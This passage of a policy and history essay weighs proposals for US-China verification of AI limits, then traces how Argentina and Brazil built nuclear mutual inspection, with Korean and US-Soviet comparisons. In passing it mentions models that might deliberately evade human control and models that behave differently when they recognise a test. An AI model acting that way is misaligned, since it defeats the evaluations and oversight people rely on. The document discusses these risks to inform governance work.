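Wasil and colleagues discuss a START-like agreement alongside a broader one. They do not claim that a two-country deal would suffice, and they warn that outside events can cause bilateral treaties to break down. Russia stopped American inspections under New START in 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty the next year, giving Western support for Ukraine as the main reason. The inspections ended even though they had not caused the quarrel. A crisis over Taiwan could end AI inspections in the same way, perhaps when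 each side most needed to know what the other was doing.

The most detailed plan for American and Chinese inspection is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It was written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that believes AI much smarter than humans could cause human extinction. The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and puts those between 10²² and 10²⁴ under supervision. The earlier example of 10,000 chips running for 90 days would use 78 times the limit.

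The draft also requires governments to declare every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 16 of them would take about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one. Smaller clusters would take even longer, which is why the draft doesn't require governments to declare them.

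An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would govern the treaty. It could act only when both agreed, and either could veto the decisions of a separate technical body. That body would coordinate the work, keep the registers of chips, and tell both countries what it learned about declared training runs. The two countries would each verify compliance for themselves, in parallel.

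Scher and colleagues leave Washington and Beijing to reach separate conclusions, whereas ABACC's Secretariat reaches a single conclusion about each country. They cite the INF Treaty and START, under which each side did its own verification, as precedents. Their arrangement could not stall over a joint verdict, as ABACC's Commission might. But the two governments could look at the same data centre and announce opposite findings, with no shared body to decide which was right.

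The draft is also far more intrusive than ABACC because it would give inspectors a veto, which ABACC's inspectors do not have. Before a supervised training run could start, inspectors representing both powers would have to be at the site and approve it in writing, and either side could refuse. A Chinese inspector could therefore stop an American company from training a model, and vice versa.

The draft is a mixed case because Scher and colleagues want every country to join but would put two in charge. They argue that a pause by the United States alone might last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both would probably fail within a couple of years, when the next country reached the same point. They expect the United States and China to bring in the rest by offering access to computing facilities and, where necessary, imposing sanctions. Other powerful states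 could later join the Council, but until then they would live under limits that the two governments had set.

Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist. They propose working toward it in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building. They differ from people who want to start small and widen later mainly in having already chosen an end goal.

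### Build a wider agency from the start

Belfield proposes an International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, that would set safety standards, monitor compliance and spread the benefits of AI. It would grow out of the AI safety institutes, the government bodies that several countries have set up to test advanced models. These institutes would first run their own tests, then share data and methods, and gradually agree on standards through international summits. Monitoring would follow, and inspections of data centres would come last.

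Governments and companies would both have reasons to take part. No government wants to enforce strict rules while another attracts business with lax ones, and companies would rather report to one system than give slightly different information to a dozen regulators. Belfield would add a stronger incentive by allowing only countries that met the agency's standards to import the most advanced AI chips. The NPT similarly restricts exports of nuclear material to countries without safeguards.

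Belfield replies to the objection that such an agency is too ambitious by pointing out that the IAEA also began modestly. Its first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and the agency took thirteen years to produce its model agreement on full inspections. Baker and Belfield therefore expect inspection to grow slowly. An AI version of ABACC would begin with detailed checks between two countries, while Belfield's agency would begin with light checks among many.

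A wider agency would also have more authority. If American inspectors accused China of breaking a rule, much of the world would see it as another move in the rivalry, while a finding by an agency with members from every region would be harder to dismiss. A quarrel between two members would do less damage too, since inspections could continue in other countries.

Hatz found that most writers who discuss an "IAEA for AI" also stress its limits. Software is much harder to monitor than uranium, AI changes faster than institutions do, and private companies develop most of it. Governments also do not agree on the dangers of AI as they did on those of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima. Belfield answers some of these objections by pointing to the chips and electricity that training needs, and expects the safety institutes' tests to supply evidence that could settle the disagreement about danger.

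Some writers who want a worldwide treaty would not model it on the IAEA. Researchers at the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a Swedish centre for research on nuclear disarmament, compared 99 ways of checking compliance in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. They expect an AI treaty to need a new model, probably a hybrid of existing ones. They explicitly leave aside whether relations between the United States and China would allow such a treaty.

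Belfield argues that companies in member countries would be less likely to move to places with weaker rules if the agency included China. But hostility between the two powers, Chinese anger at American controls on chip exports, or American fears of Chinese espionage could keep China out. Belfield therefore thinks an agency of American allies without China is more likely. The allies control the supply of advanced chips and could use it to reward countries that joined. However, American officials would still have no inspectors in China, the country that worries them most, whereas ABACC lets Argentina and Brazil inspect each other.

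The failure of the Baruch Plan for nuclear control is also a warning against this version. Hatz reports that one group of researchers blames that failure on Soviet suspicion that the plan would make American dominance permanent. The group concludes that rivals will not accept an AI plan that locks in one country's lead. China could easily suspect the same of a chip-rationing agency run by American allies.

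Events since Belfield wrote in September 2024 have mostly made a single worldwide agency less likely. The safety institutes formed an international network that November, without China. By July 2026 China was proposing a world AI cooperation organisation, while officials at a G7 meeting had discussed an American-led coalition to shape AI rules. The most likely form of the "wider agency" may now be two agencies, one without the United States and one without China.

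### Leave mutual inspection out

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thinks that agreements "with real teeth" are probably impossible for now. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), he proposes "AI safety in parallel" instead. He argues that each country should make its own AI safer because this serves its own interests, whatever the other does. The two governments would still talk, so that each could learn from the other and see how seriously it takes the dangers.

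The strongest reason for this approach is that nobody yet knows how to keep increasingly powerful AI safe, and a treaty cannot supply that knowledge. A government that tested its models only as a concession to a rival would probably test them badly. Sheehan would therefore keep safety out of any bargain over chip exports and have the Americans walk away if the Chinese side wanted only such a bargain.

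The exchanges could still be quite technical. Sheehan suggests sharing ways to test whether a model can discover new pathogens or deliberately evade human control, while monitoring how much each method would also help someone build those abilities. A technique that made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable would be worth sharing even with an adversary. Both sides could learn, since China has four years of experience with compulsory registration and testing of AI models and American officials have much less.

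Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander want even less from the talks. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (Brookings Institution, 2026), they propose that technical experts from the two governments meet regularly to compare methods for a short list of risks, such as cyberattacks and help with biological weapons. The talks would not aim for a treaty or even shared norms. Limits on releasing models might come up eventually, but only after the meetings had restored a minimum of trust.

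Their model is the joint statement of November 2024, in which Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander argue that neither country adopted this policy in exchange for the other adopting it. The two governments negotiated only when and how to announce it. A policy that each country would follow anyway needs no inspectors, but it also changes little.

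Others want more from the dialogue. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, has called for agreements that put some constraints on Chinese AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. The industry analyst Paul Triolo wants a system for managing crises, with red lines on issues such as AI-enabled cyberattacks and model theft. MacCarthy and Schonander reject both proposals as too ambitious for the next phase.

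A standing channel for emergencies is a middle option between these positions and inspection. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, model theirs on an existing agreement between the American and Chinese militaries on safety at sea. The two countries would agree on what counts as an AI incident, share information routinely, notify each other when something went wrong, and review it together afterwards. Neither would send inspectors, but each could sometimes tell if the other had broken its promise to report incidents, because a serious accident that it was never notified of might become public.

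Even specialists in nuclear monitoring have proposed measures short of inspection. Camp and Bachman (2025) wrote *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* for Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory with a centre for cooperative monitoring. Their main options were talks on military AI, a summit between the two countries' leaders, and more scientists in unofficial meetings. If relations with China became too poor for any of these, they suggested that the United States work with Britain and Japan.

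Parallel action gives each government little protection if the other is lying. Sheehan argues, plausibly, that long technical conversations show whether the other side has really thought about a risk. But someone who understands a risk may still decide to take it, and may be better at hiding that decision. Sheehan admits that the approach may not be enough, depending on how the technology develops, and that both countries would then have to adapt quickly. By Baker's reasoning, adapting quickly would be much easier if they had already built a small inspection system.

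Dong concedes that the record of arms control offers only limited guidance for AI, because models are opaque, developers update them quickly, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Opponents of inspection could cite this concession, but Dong concludes instead that checks on AI would have to be continuous, independent and jointly designed. On that view, an annual inventory like ABACC's would be too infrequent for a model that its developer changes every few weeks.

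### Where the answers part

Hardly anyone in this debate believes that Washington and Beijing trust each other, but they disagree about how much trust limits on AI would need. Sheehan thinks trust is unnecessary because neither side would rely on the other's promises. MacCarthy and Schonander think some trust has to come before any limits, and Dong thinks good verification reduces the need for it. ABACC is useful evidence here, and the advice it supports depends on whether Argentina and Brazil trusted each other before their inspectors started work or came to do so afterwards.

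Whether two countries are enough depends on what they promise. Scher and colleagues are right that a third country could defeat an agreement meant to stop anyone from building a dangerous system. Third countries matter much less if the aim is for each rival to know that the other is not secretly breaking a particular agreement, as it was when Argentina and Brazil created ABACC.

The sides also differ on how much an inspector could establish and how much doubt a government should accept. Baker is optimistic about checking training that uses thousands of specialised chips, but much of the literature in Hatz's review is doubtful about checking software. Even with good instruments, how much doubt to accept is a political choice. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes how American and Soviet negotiators could not agree on how many inspections a nuclear test ban needed, because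 earthquakes and underground explosions could look alike to seismologists. Each side's number reflected how much uncertainty its government would tolerate, not a technical expert's estimate, and the treaty they signed in 1963 left out underground tests.

People who fear different disasters will choose different numbers. Baker notes that the early IAEA system repeatedly missed secret facilities, but that each of those weapons programmes was discovered or abandoned before it produced a bomb. A weak system could therefore be improved after it failed. Scher and colleagues think a single superintelligence, built anywhere, could be fatal, which would leave no chance to learn from a failure. Someone who mainly fears AI-assisted cyberattacks can accept Baker's approach much more easily.

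They also disagree about secrecy. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information and the loss of America's lead among the drawbacks of their treaty. Baker is more hopeful, since the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Hatz describes a study by Jeffrey Ding of American cooperation with Russia and China on nuclear safety. It found that sharing more complex technology took much more trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. The same problem would probably arise with frontier AI, which is also highly complex.

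The proposals also differ on who should inspect. Scher and colleagues want inspectors who represent the two powers, Belfield would use an international agency, and Dong prefers independent third parties. ABACC's practice of borrowing engineers from the industry is another option.

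## Did Argentina and Brazil trust each other before they inspected each other?

Argentina and Brazil hardly trusted each other in the mid-1970s, but they trusted each other a good deal by the time ABACC's inspectors started work in 1992. In between, each gradually let the other see more of its nuclear programme, with some long pauses. This history offers some support both to MacCarthy and Schonander, who expect trust to come before limits on AI, and to Dong, who thinks good verification makes trust less necessary. On balance, it suggests that full inspection needed some trust first, and that informal visits to each other's plants produced part of that trust.

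*The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation* (Mallea, Spektor and Wheeler, 2015) provides the most detailed evidence. It is the transcript of a three-day meeting in Rio de Janeiro in March 2012, where historians questioned seven retired Argentine and Brazilian officials and used newly declassified documents to test their memories. Mallea, Spektor and Wheeler warn that the officials tended to remember the process as smoother than the documents show. Diplomats in both countries have a reason to describe it as smooth, because they have long used ABACC's success to argue against more intrusive inspection by outsiders.

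### Shared complaints and a quarrel over a river, 1967–1979

The Treaty of Tlatelolco, which opened for signature in 1967, bans nuclear weapons from Latin America and the Caribbean. Argentina and Brazil negotiated it almost as a single delegation, according to Roberto Ornstein, a naval officer who advised the Argentine side and later ran international affairs at Argentina's atomic energy commission. Both wanted to keep the right to "peaceful nuclear explosions", which some engineers then hoped to use to dig canals. Such a device could also destroy a city, so this right would have taken either country most of the way to a bomb. Neither let the treaty take full effect on its territory until 1994. Both also refused to join the NPT, which they thought unfair to countries without nuclear weapons.

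Argentina and Brazil were already used to dealing fairly with each other at the IAEA. Luiz Augusto de Castro Neves, a Brazilian diplomat who worked on nuclear policy, recalled that they agreed in 1962 to take turns in the one Board seat reserved for the region's most advanced nuclear country. They were still doing so fifty years later. But neither country learned much about what was happening in the other's laboratories from sharing a seat and a list of complaints.

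Outside the nuclear field, relations were bad. Brazil and Paraguay were planning a huge dam at Itaipu on the Paraná River, a few kilometres upstream of the Argentine border, and Brazil expected it to supply about 30% of its energy. Argentina feared that Itaipu would rule out its planned dam downstream at Corpus and make the river's level unpredictable for its ports. Some Argentines talked of a "water bomb", in which Brazil would open the floodgates and flood the plains. For years Argentina had avoided building roads and bridges in its border provinces in case a Brazilian army used them.

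Officials drafted a nuclear cooperation agreement four times between 1967 and 1979, and each attempt failed. General Ernesto Geisel, Brazil's president for much of the 1970s, insisted on settling the two countries' river dispute first.

Meanwhile each side looked for clues. In 1974 Castro Neves accompanied a group from Brazil's war college to Atucha, Argentina's first nuclear power station, with a list of questions from Brazilian specialists. He asked how long the fuel stayed in the reactor, because fuel that comes out early contains plutonium better suited to bombs. After five or six such questions the plant's director told him not to worry, since the Argentines weren't building the bomb.

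In 1978 Argentina announced that it would build a plant at Ezeiza, near Buenos Aires, to extract plutonium from used fuel. Luiz Felipe Lampreia, then an adviser to Brazil's foreign minister, thought this was perhaps the most anxious moment in the relationship. Castro Neves remembered the anxiety passing quickly once Brazilian technicians had visited Ezeiza and seen how small the plant was. If he is right, a visit reassured Brazil at a time when the two governments still trusted each other very little. Argentina's legal position was also reassuring, because the used fuel from its power reactors was under IAEA safeguards and Argentina couldn't extract the plutonium without German or Canadian permission.

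The first known proposal for the two countries to inspect each other came from Paul Findley, a Republican congressman from Illinois. He visited both capitals in August 1977 and suggested mutual inspections outside the NPT to calm suspicions in Washington and elsewhere. Brazil's foreign ministry rejected the plan immediately. The Argentines were interested and raised the idea with Brazil repeatedly over the following years.

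Argentina, Brazil and Paraguay settled their dispute over the dams in October 1979 with an agreement that made Itaipu and Corpus compatible. Brazil's new president, General João Figueiredo, had lived in Argentina as a boy while his father was in exile, and he wanted to resolve the dispute within his first year. Argentina had come close to war with Chile in late 1978 and had good reason to want a quiet border with Brazil.

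### Two military governments sign an agreement, 1980–1983

In May 1980 Figueiredo flew to Buenos Aires, the first Brazilian head of state to visit since 1935, and the two military governments signed their first nuclear cooperation agreement. It included no inspections, and neither country renounced nuclear explosives.

The practical projects were modest. Argentina lent Brazil natural uranium, and Brazil returned it with a little extra as interest. A Brazilian company made the bottom section of the pressure vessel for Argentina's Atucha II reactor. Two other projects failed. Argentina's method of purifying uranium didn't work on Brazilian ore, and the company that ran Brazil's power reactor refused to test Argentine fuel tubes because nobody had consulted it.

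In 1980, Argentina and Brazil could see only the least important parts of each other's nuclear programmes, because neither showed the other its most sensitive work. Argentina was secretly building an enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu in Patagonia. Even Ornstein, who ran the atomic energy commission's foreign relations and had known its head since childhood, was unaware of it. Brazil's army, navy and air force each had their own secret project, funded largely by uranium sales to Iraq.

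On 18 November 1983, a few weeks before it gave up power, Argentina's military government announced that it had enriched uranium. President Reynaldo Bignone had written to Brazil's president, João Figueiredo, beforehand, a courtesy he did not extend to the rest of Latin America. The news still surprised the Brazilian government, and a Brazilian newspaper reported on its front page that Argentina could now build a bomb.

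A diplomat at the Brazilian embassy then studied the electricity supply around Pilcaniyeu. The plant used gaseous diffusion, in which powerful compressors force uranium gas through membranes, and the diplomat concluded that the area didn't have enough electricity to run them on a significant scale. Brazil could therefore judge what Argentina was able to do without having to trust its stated intentions. Agents at the same embassy had reported in 1982 that Argentina was the developing world's strongest candidate to become a nuclear power but was not building a bomb at the time.

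This reassurance had limits. Brazil's nuclear establishment responded to the announcement by redoubling its work on centrifuge enrichment. But Brazil's leaders did not treat Pilcaniyeu as a military threat, and the talks went on.

### An offer of inspections that Brazil refused, 1984–1986

Raúl Alfonsín became Argentina's elected president in December 1983, after the military government lost the Falklands War to Britain. Some members of his party suspected that the armed forces had been working on a bomb. A commission led by the foreign minister, Dante Caputo, spent about three months interviewing the atomic energy commission's scientists and reading its documents, and found only peaceful work. Argentina's civilian leaders had to find out what their own country had been doing before they could assure Brazil that its nuclear work was peaceful.

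A few months after the Pilcaniyeu announcement, the Brazilian diplomat Roberto Abdenur informally suggested that both countries renounce nuclear explosions. Argentina accepted, but Brazil then withdrew the suggestion because its foreign ministry could not get the rest of the government to support it.

In 1985 Argentina proposed mutual inspections, and Brazil declined. According to Castro Neves, this was because Brazil's navy, air force and nuclear commission all had secret work, and each was willing to let inspectors see the others' work but not its own.

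Suspicion was high that year, at least among soldiers. In September General Leônidas Pires Gonçalves, Brazil's army minister, told newspapers that Argentina could test a bomb at any moment and that Brazil needed money for its own programme. Brazilian military aircraft twice left their flight plans to fly over Pilcaniyeu. The army also warned Brazil's foreign minister about the danger from Argentina and said that Brazilian ammunition would last five hours in a war. Ornstein was astonished to hear about the ammunition in 2012, because Argentine officers had assumed that a Brazilian army could easily reach Buenos Aires.

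Some of this was probably about budgets, and Ornstein admitted that armed forces choose imaginary wars partly to justify their equipment. Budgets don't explain the overflights as easily, because somebody in the Brazilian air force wanted to know what was at Pilcaniyeu and didn't think asking would be enough.

Alfonsín knew about the overflights and the general's remarks when he flew to Foz do Iguaçu, near the Itaipu dam, to meet President José Sarney in November 1985. Sarney had taken office that year after 21 years of military rule in Brazil. Alfonsín offered to visit the dam, which his country had long opposed. Sarney accepted and later said the visit had been his own idea.

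The presidents declared that their nuclear programmes were exclusively peaceful. Argentina offered inspections, but Brazil refused them and proposed a joint working group, which the presidents set up instead. Brazil's refusal is the strongest evidence in this history for the view that inspection needs trust, because it came when suspicion was high and inspections would have been most informative.

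In August 1986, the newspaper *Folha de São Paulo* revealed deep shafts at an air force site at Serra do Cachimbo, in northern Brazil, and reported that the air force had drilled them for nuclear tests. When Argentina asked for an explanation, Brazil replied that the shafts were for nuclear waste. Adolfo Saracho, who ran nuclear affairs at Argentina's foreign ministry, said relations were so good by then that his government asked for nothing more.

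Ornstein and his colleagues doubted that the site was meant for storing waste, because it seemed poorly suited to that. Castro Neves later confirmed that water flooded the pits. He also disclosed that an air force general had proposed to President Figueiredo that Brazil set off a nuclear explosion on 14 March 1985, the day before it returned to civilian rule, to show off the military government's achievements. The general admitted in his paper that Brazil lacked the means, and Figueiredo dismissed the idea as madness. The general had wanted to use enriched uranium that Brazil had bought from China. Argentina learned of that purchase only much later.

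In 1986, Argentina trusted Brazil without being able to check. This turned out well, but Argentina could not have known that it would. Its confidence was based on Brazil's limited industrial ability and the presidents' relationship, and it knew nothing about the general's proposal.

### The presidents open the plants, 1987–1998

A series of presidential visits and joint declarations followed. The dates below come from the histories published by ABACC and the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International.

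| Date and place | What the two countries did | What each could see |
|---|---|---|
| December 1986, Brasília | Agreed to exchange more information and named areas for joint work | What the other chose to report |
| July 1987, Viedma | Declared that they would end secrecy; Sarney visited Pilcaniyeu | Brazil saw Argentina's enrichment plant |
| April 1988, Iperó | Made the working group a permanent committee; Alfonsín visited the Aramar centre | Argentina saw Brazil's enrichment plant |
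| November 1988, Ezeiza | Promised further cooperation; Sarney visited the plutonium plant | Brazil's president saw the project that had worried it in 1978 |
| November 1990, Foz do Iguaçu | Adopted the Common System and agreed to begin mutual inspections | Accounts of all nuclear material, which the other could check |
| July 1991, Guadalajara | Gave up all nuclear explosives and created ABACC | The same, through a permanent agency with legal rights |
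| December 1991, Vienna | Signed the Quadripartite Agreement with the IAEA | The same, with international inspectors present |

Brazil's specialists learned little from Sarney's visit to Pilcaniyeu about how much uranium Argentina had, because a president on a tour can't find a hidden pipe or check the accounts. Its value was in making it harder for him to argue at home for hiding Brazil's own enrichment plant. Rex Nazaré, who ran Brazil's nuclear commission, had opposed opening that plant because he feared that one visit would lead to pressure for more. He was right, and scientists and technicians followed the presidents with visits of their own.

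In 1987 Brazil announced that it, too, could enrich uranium. Sarney sent his adviser Rubens Ricupero to tell Alfonsín before the public knew, as Argentina had done for Brazil in 1983. Ricupero thought the breakthrough made cooperation easier, because Brazil's nuclear officials had not wanted to open up or accept limits while they were behind. He compared the breakthrough to tying a game. People who would otherwise want to catch up are easier to persuade when an agreement is between equals.

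Away from the ceremonies, officials and engineers were working out how to merge the two national accounting systems. Dunlap says a technical group met every month, alternating between the countries, whereas Saracho remembered the joint working group meeting about every four months. Both could be right if the engineers met between the diplomats' sessions. By then the two governments were also exchanging declarations of their nuclear inventories, according to an article in Nuclear Engineering International by Carlos Feu Alvim, ABACC's first Brazilian Secretary, and Leonam dos Santos Guimarães.

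Carlos Menem replaced Alfonsín in 1989 and Fernando Collor replaced Sarney in 1990. Foreign observers worried that the new presidents would abandon the policy, but Menem and Collor completed it within two years. In September 1990 Collor publicly closed one of the Cachimbo pits, and in November the two presidents approved the Common System. ABACC followed in 1991. When its inspectors arrived the next year, each country gained the right to see the other's nuclear material on a schedule, instead of only at the host's discretion.

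The Treaty of Tlatelolco took effect for Argentina and Brazil in 1994. Argentina joined the NPT in 1995. Brazil joined in 1998, thirty years after the NPT opened for signature and six years after the mutual inspections began.

### Why the rivalry eased

Historians disagree about how dangerous the rivalry was. Some believe that each government feared the other's programme and that the two were close to an arms race. Others, including the Argentine diplomat Julio Carasales, argue that neither country saw the other as an enemy the way India and Pakistan do. Mallea and colleagues compared the documents with the officials' memories and agree with the second group.

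Dunlap takes the same view, quoting another scholar's description of the two as "rivals rather than mortal enemies". Doyle reports in *Nuclear Rapprochement in Argentina and Brazil* that participants at a 1998 workshop at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, agreed, and thought cooperation was possible because the countries' security worries about each other were never "overriding". Argentina faced more pressing threats from Chile and Britain. During the Falklands War, Brazil grounded British bombers that landed there to refuel, and afterwards it represented Argentina's interests in London.

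*The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation between Brazil and Argentina* (Spektor, 2015) finds that the Brazilian officers who wanted a bomb never gained much political influence. The navy won the struggle for control of the nuclear programme, and it argued against weapons because it wanted nuclear engines for submarines.

A mild rivalry explains why the shocks of 1983 and 1986 did so little damage, but it can't explain why the two countries started to cooperate. Resentment of outsiders is a more convincing explanation for that. President Carter's administration tried to stop West Germany from selling Brazil a complete nuclear industry and refused to supply enriched uranium for a research reactor that Argentina was building in Peru. A 1978 American law cut off nuclear exports to countries that did not accept full safeguards. Carlos Castro Madero, the admiral who ran Argentina's atomic energy commission,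 expected this pressure to grow and thought visible cooperation with Brazil was the best defence against it. Lampreia recalled that Warren Christopher, who led the first American mission to Brazil, told him years later that it was the biggest mistake of his life.

American officials also helped. Once they realised that pressure was failing, and the CIA was reporting that neither country had a weapons programme, they began to support mutual inspections. They later paid for some of the training in nuclear accounting.

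Engineers also deserve some of the credit. The ABACC director Sonia Fernández Moreno told Dunlap that trust began among nuclear engineers and technicians and "trickled upward" to the politicians. Castro Madero and his Brazilian counterpart, Hervásio de Carvalho, had known each other for years as members of the IAEA's Board, and officials at the two commissions began regular technical exchanges in January 1977. But the engineers' goodwill could not produce an agreement while the river quarrel lasted. Ornstein, who was on the technical side, added that once the politicians did agree, the diplomats worked together better than the technical people. Fernández Moreno is probably right about where trust began, but her account understates the role of the 1979 settlement.

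Military governments settled the dams quarrel and signed the 1980 agreement, and an Argentine military government was the first to take an interest in mutual inspection. Mallea and colleagues agree with the historian John Redick and others that cooperation came before democracy, which then deepened it. These dates don't fit very well with the 2016 joint statement by the two foreign ministers on the anniversary of the Bilateral Agreement, which gave democracy the main role and said its return in the 1980s radically changed how the countries saw each other (Serra and Malcorra, 2016).

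Apart from the technicians' trip to Ezeiza, every known visit to a sensitive plant took place under civilian presidents, who had their own reasons for wanting the military's secret projects in the open. Sarney said in 2005 that he had ordered the Cachimbo shafts closed and that the armed forces had not obeyed. Foreign visits could help an elected president in that position expose such projects, a benefit a general would not get. China has no such division between soldiers and elected politicians, so the 1980 agreement is more encouraging for inspections there than the visits of 1987 and 1988.

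Economic problems best explain why the last steps went so quickly. Both countries had heavy foreign debts and high inflation in the 1980s, and their finance ministries thought the nuclear programmes wasted money and scared away foreign investors. The United States had also blocked sales of advanced computers to Brazil because it was suspicious of Brazil's nuclear programme. Menem and Collor had won their elections by promising to repair the economy, and they treated nuclear policy as part of that job. Under them, Argentina stopped building the Ezeiza plant and Brazil shelved a reactor that could have made plutonium. Inspections were easier to accept by then because both countries had already decided to give up much of what they might have wanted to hide.

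### Three conditions, and how much trust was enough

Fernández Moreno and her Brazilian fellow director, Orpet Peixoto, told Dunlap that to found ABACC, the two countries' technical systems had to match, their political and military leaders had to build confidence in each other, and both countries had to be willing to accept the strict demands of an inspection agency.

Peixoto put particular weight on the first. He said the politicians could decide to create the agency only after technical groups had spent the second half of the 1980s making the two countries' systems of accounting for nuclear material compatible. If that work had started only after the signing at Guadalajara, ABACC could hardly have carried out its first inspections the following year.

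The third condition may be the rarest. Both directors observed that countries are much more willing to promise not to have nuclear weapons than to let inspectors in. When Dunlap wrote in 2022, 114 countries belonged to nuclear-weapon-free zones and only two to ABACC. Argentina and Brazil made that promise in their 1985 declaration, five years before they agreed to inspections.

Two insiders at a successful agency can't show from one case that all three conditions are necessary. Their list describes what Argentina and Brazil had by 1991, and a pair of countries with only two of the three might also have succeeded. Peixoto himself thought that parts of ABACC's system might work in the Middle East, where mutual confidence is scarce.

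The second condition also covers two different beliefs. One is that a rival is not about to build a bomb, and the other is that it would keep its word if nobody were watching. Argentina and Brazil held the first belief early, because each could see that the other lacked the factories to build a bomb, and that was enough for them to open their plants to each other. They came to hold the second slowly, and perhaps never completely. Mallea and colleagues report that low-level suspicion and recrimination have occasionally resurfaced since ABACC began.

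Sarney and Alfonsín took political risks, but by the time they met, Brazil had already estimated Pilcaniyeu's power supply and Brazilian technicians had seen Ezeiza. The Wilson Center's summary of *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation* describes the two presidents as taking a "leap of faith", which understates what Brazil already knew.

The leap also depended on who was president, which made it fragile. Sarney took office only because Tancredo Neves, whom Brazil's electoral college had chosen, fell ill on the eve of his inauguration and died. In early 1985 Neves had asked Nazaré whether Brazil was ready to respond if the Argentines did "something unacceptable". Ricupero, who advised both men, thought Neves would have kept relations with Argentina correct but done little more to improve them.

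Inspections do not depend on who is president in the same way. Ornstein recalled that Sarney's remarks about the Cachimbo shafts revived old doubts among Argentina's nuclear specialists when they appeared in 2005. In 1986 Argentina could only ask Brazil for an explanation and accept the answer, but by 2005 its own experts had been inspecting Brazilian plants for thirteen years.

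## Mutual inspection between other rivals

Argentina and Brazil are the only rivals that have set up a joint inspectorate, ABACC, and kept it running, but others have tried mutual inspection. North and South Korea promised inspections within months of ABACC's founding but never carried any out. The United States and the Soviet Union carried out well over a thousand without a joint agency, even though they had far more reason to fear each other than Argentina and Brazil did. American and Chinese nuclear weapons laboratories got only as far as technical exchanges in the 1990s, before accusations of spying ended them. Mutual inspection therefore seems possible between hostile countries, but a permanent joint agency like ABACC looks more like an exception.

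### North and South Korea, 1991–1993

On 13 December 1991, the day Argentina and Brazil signed the Quadripartite Agreement in Vienna, the prime ministers of North and South Korea finished four days of talks. At the talks, the South proposed a trial of mutual inspections. It would open an air base at Kunsan and one civilian nuclear site, and in return its inspectors would visit an air base at Sunchon and the nuclear complex at Yongbyon, where it suspected the North of extracting plutonium. The North put off answering, according to *Regional Non-Nuclear Options from South Korea's Perspective*, a 1994 paper by the South Korean researcher Seongwhun Cheon.

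By the end of the month the two governments had agreed on a joint declaration that neither would have nuclear weapons, or plants for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium. This went further than Brazil and Argentina's agreement, which let both keep their enrichment plants. Under the declaration, each side would inspect sites "chosen by the other side and agreed upon between the two sides", in the text NTI publishes. Either government could refuse the sites the other picked, so the declaration left open the hardest question, which sites would be inspected.

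A Joint Nuclear Control Commission of North and South Korea began negotiating inspection rules in March 1992. The South proposed that each side make up to 56 visits a year, 20 of them to military bases. Most would be regular inspections of agreed sites, but up to 12 times a year each government could inspect any site on 24 hours' notice, and the host could not refuse. The North replied that this would violate the two countries' denuclearization declaration, which required both sides to agree on each site.

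The number of inspections was probably not the obstacle, since 56 visits by each side would have made 112 a year, as many as ABACC carried out in 2024. The two sides were much further apart on which places to inspect. The North offered inspections of Yongbyon in exchange for simultaneous inspections of every American military base in the South. It wanted to verify that the United States had removed its nuclear weapons from the South, as South Korea's president had announced in December. The North argued that his announcement proved nothing because he had never controlled the weapons.

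South Korea answered that the IAEA had been inspecting its nuclear plants since 1975, and that it would not open military bases in exchange for access to nuclear sites that the North should have opened anyway. In return for inspections of American bases, it wanted to inspect North Korean bases. Each government was asking to inspect what the other most relied on for its survival. Argentina and Brazil avoided this problem because their system covered only nuclear material.

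In *Reducing Nuclear Dangers on the Korean Peninsula*, Graham (2019) writes that the quarrel over American bases reached a crisis in June 1992 and that the commission's work halted in December. Suspicion about plutonium at Yongbyon was growing, and the United States and South Korea were preparing to resume a large joint military exercise they had cancelled the previous year. In March 1993 North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT. The declaration has no termination clause, so Graham considers it arguably still in force, though "moribund".

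The two Koreas did have support from an outside agency, the IAEA. The North let IAEA inspectors in during 1992, and they found inconsistencies in its account of its nuclear work. That September it allowed them brief visits to two more sites. According to the IAEA, one had nothing to do with nuclear work. At the other, the inspectors saw only the visible part of what looked like a one-storey building under military control, and the agency later received information that it had an underground level. *Applying ABACC Experiences to the Korean Peninsula*, which Cheon presented at a workshop in July 2001, says the agency's request for a special inspection then made the talks between the two Koreas harder. The IAEA's expertise and evidence could not give the two governments a reason to open up to each other.

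In 1994 Cheon blamed the failure partly on the lack of any trust and partly on the North's closed political system. Neither Korea could monitor the other well from a distance, so inspectors on the ground would have had to do all the checking. At the 2001 workshop Cheon added that the two Koreas were wrong to agree to inspections before taking any steps to build confidence. Cheon proposed restarting with easy exchanges, moving on to inspections of only nuclear sites, and ending with a Korean version of ABACC that worked alongside the IAEA. Unlike ABACC, the new agency would control the supply of nuclear material in both countries.

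Others at the workshop doubted that the order of the steps was the problem. One said that not knowing how a wedding works isn't what keeps couples from marrying, and added that neither Argentina nor Brazil had ever feared being wiped out by the other. Another participant thought Cheon was wrong to separate confidence-building from inspections. Before inspections can start, the two sides have to list their plants, declare their stocks and make preliminary visits, and this work itself builds confidence. The South American record supports that view, but only for governments that are willing to begin.

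### The United States and the Soviet Union, 1988–2001

The INF Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987, banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Each side had to destroy its stock within three years. According to the State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001), the United States eliminated 846 missiles and the Soviet Union 1,846.

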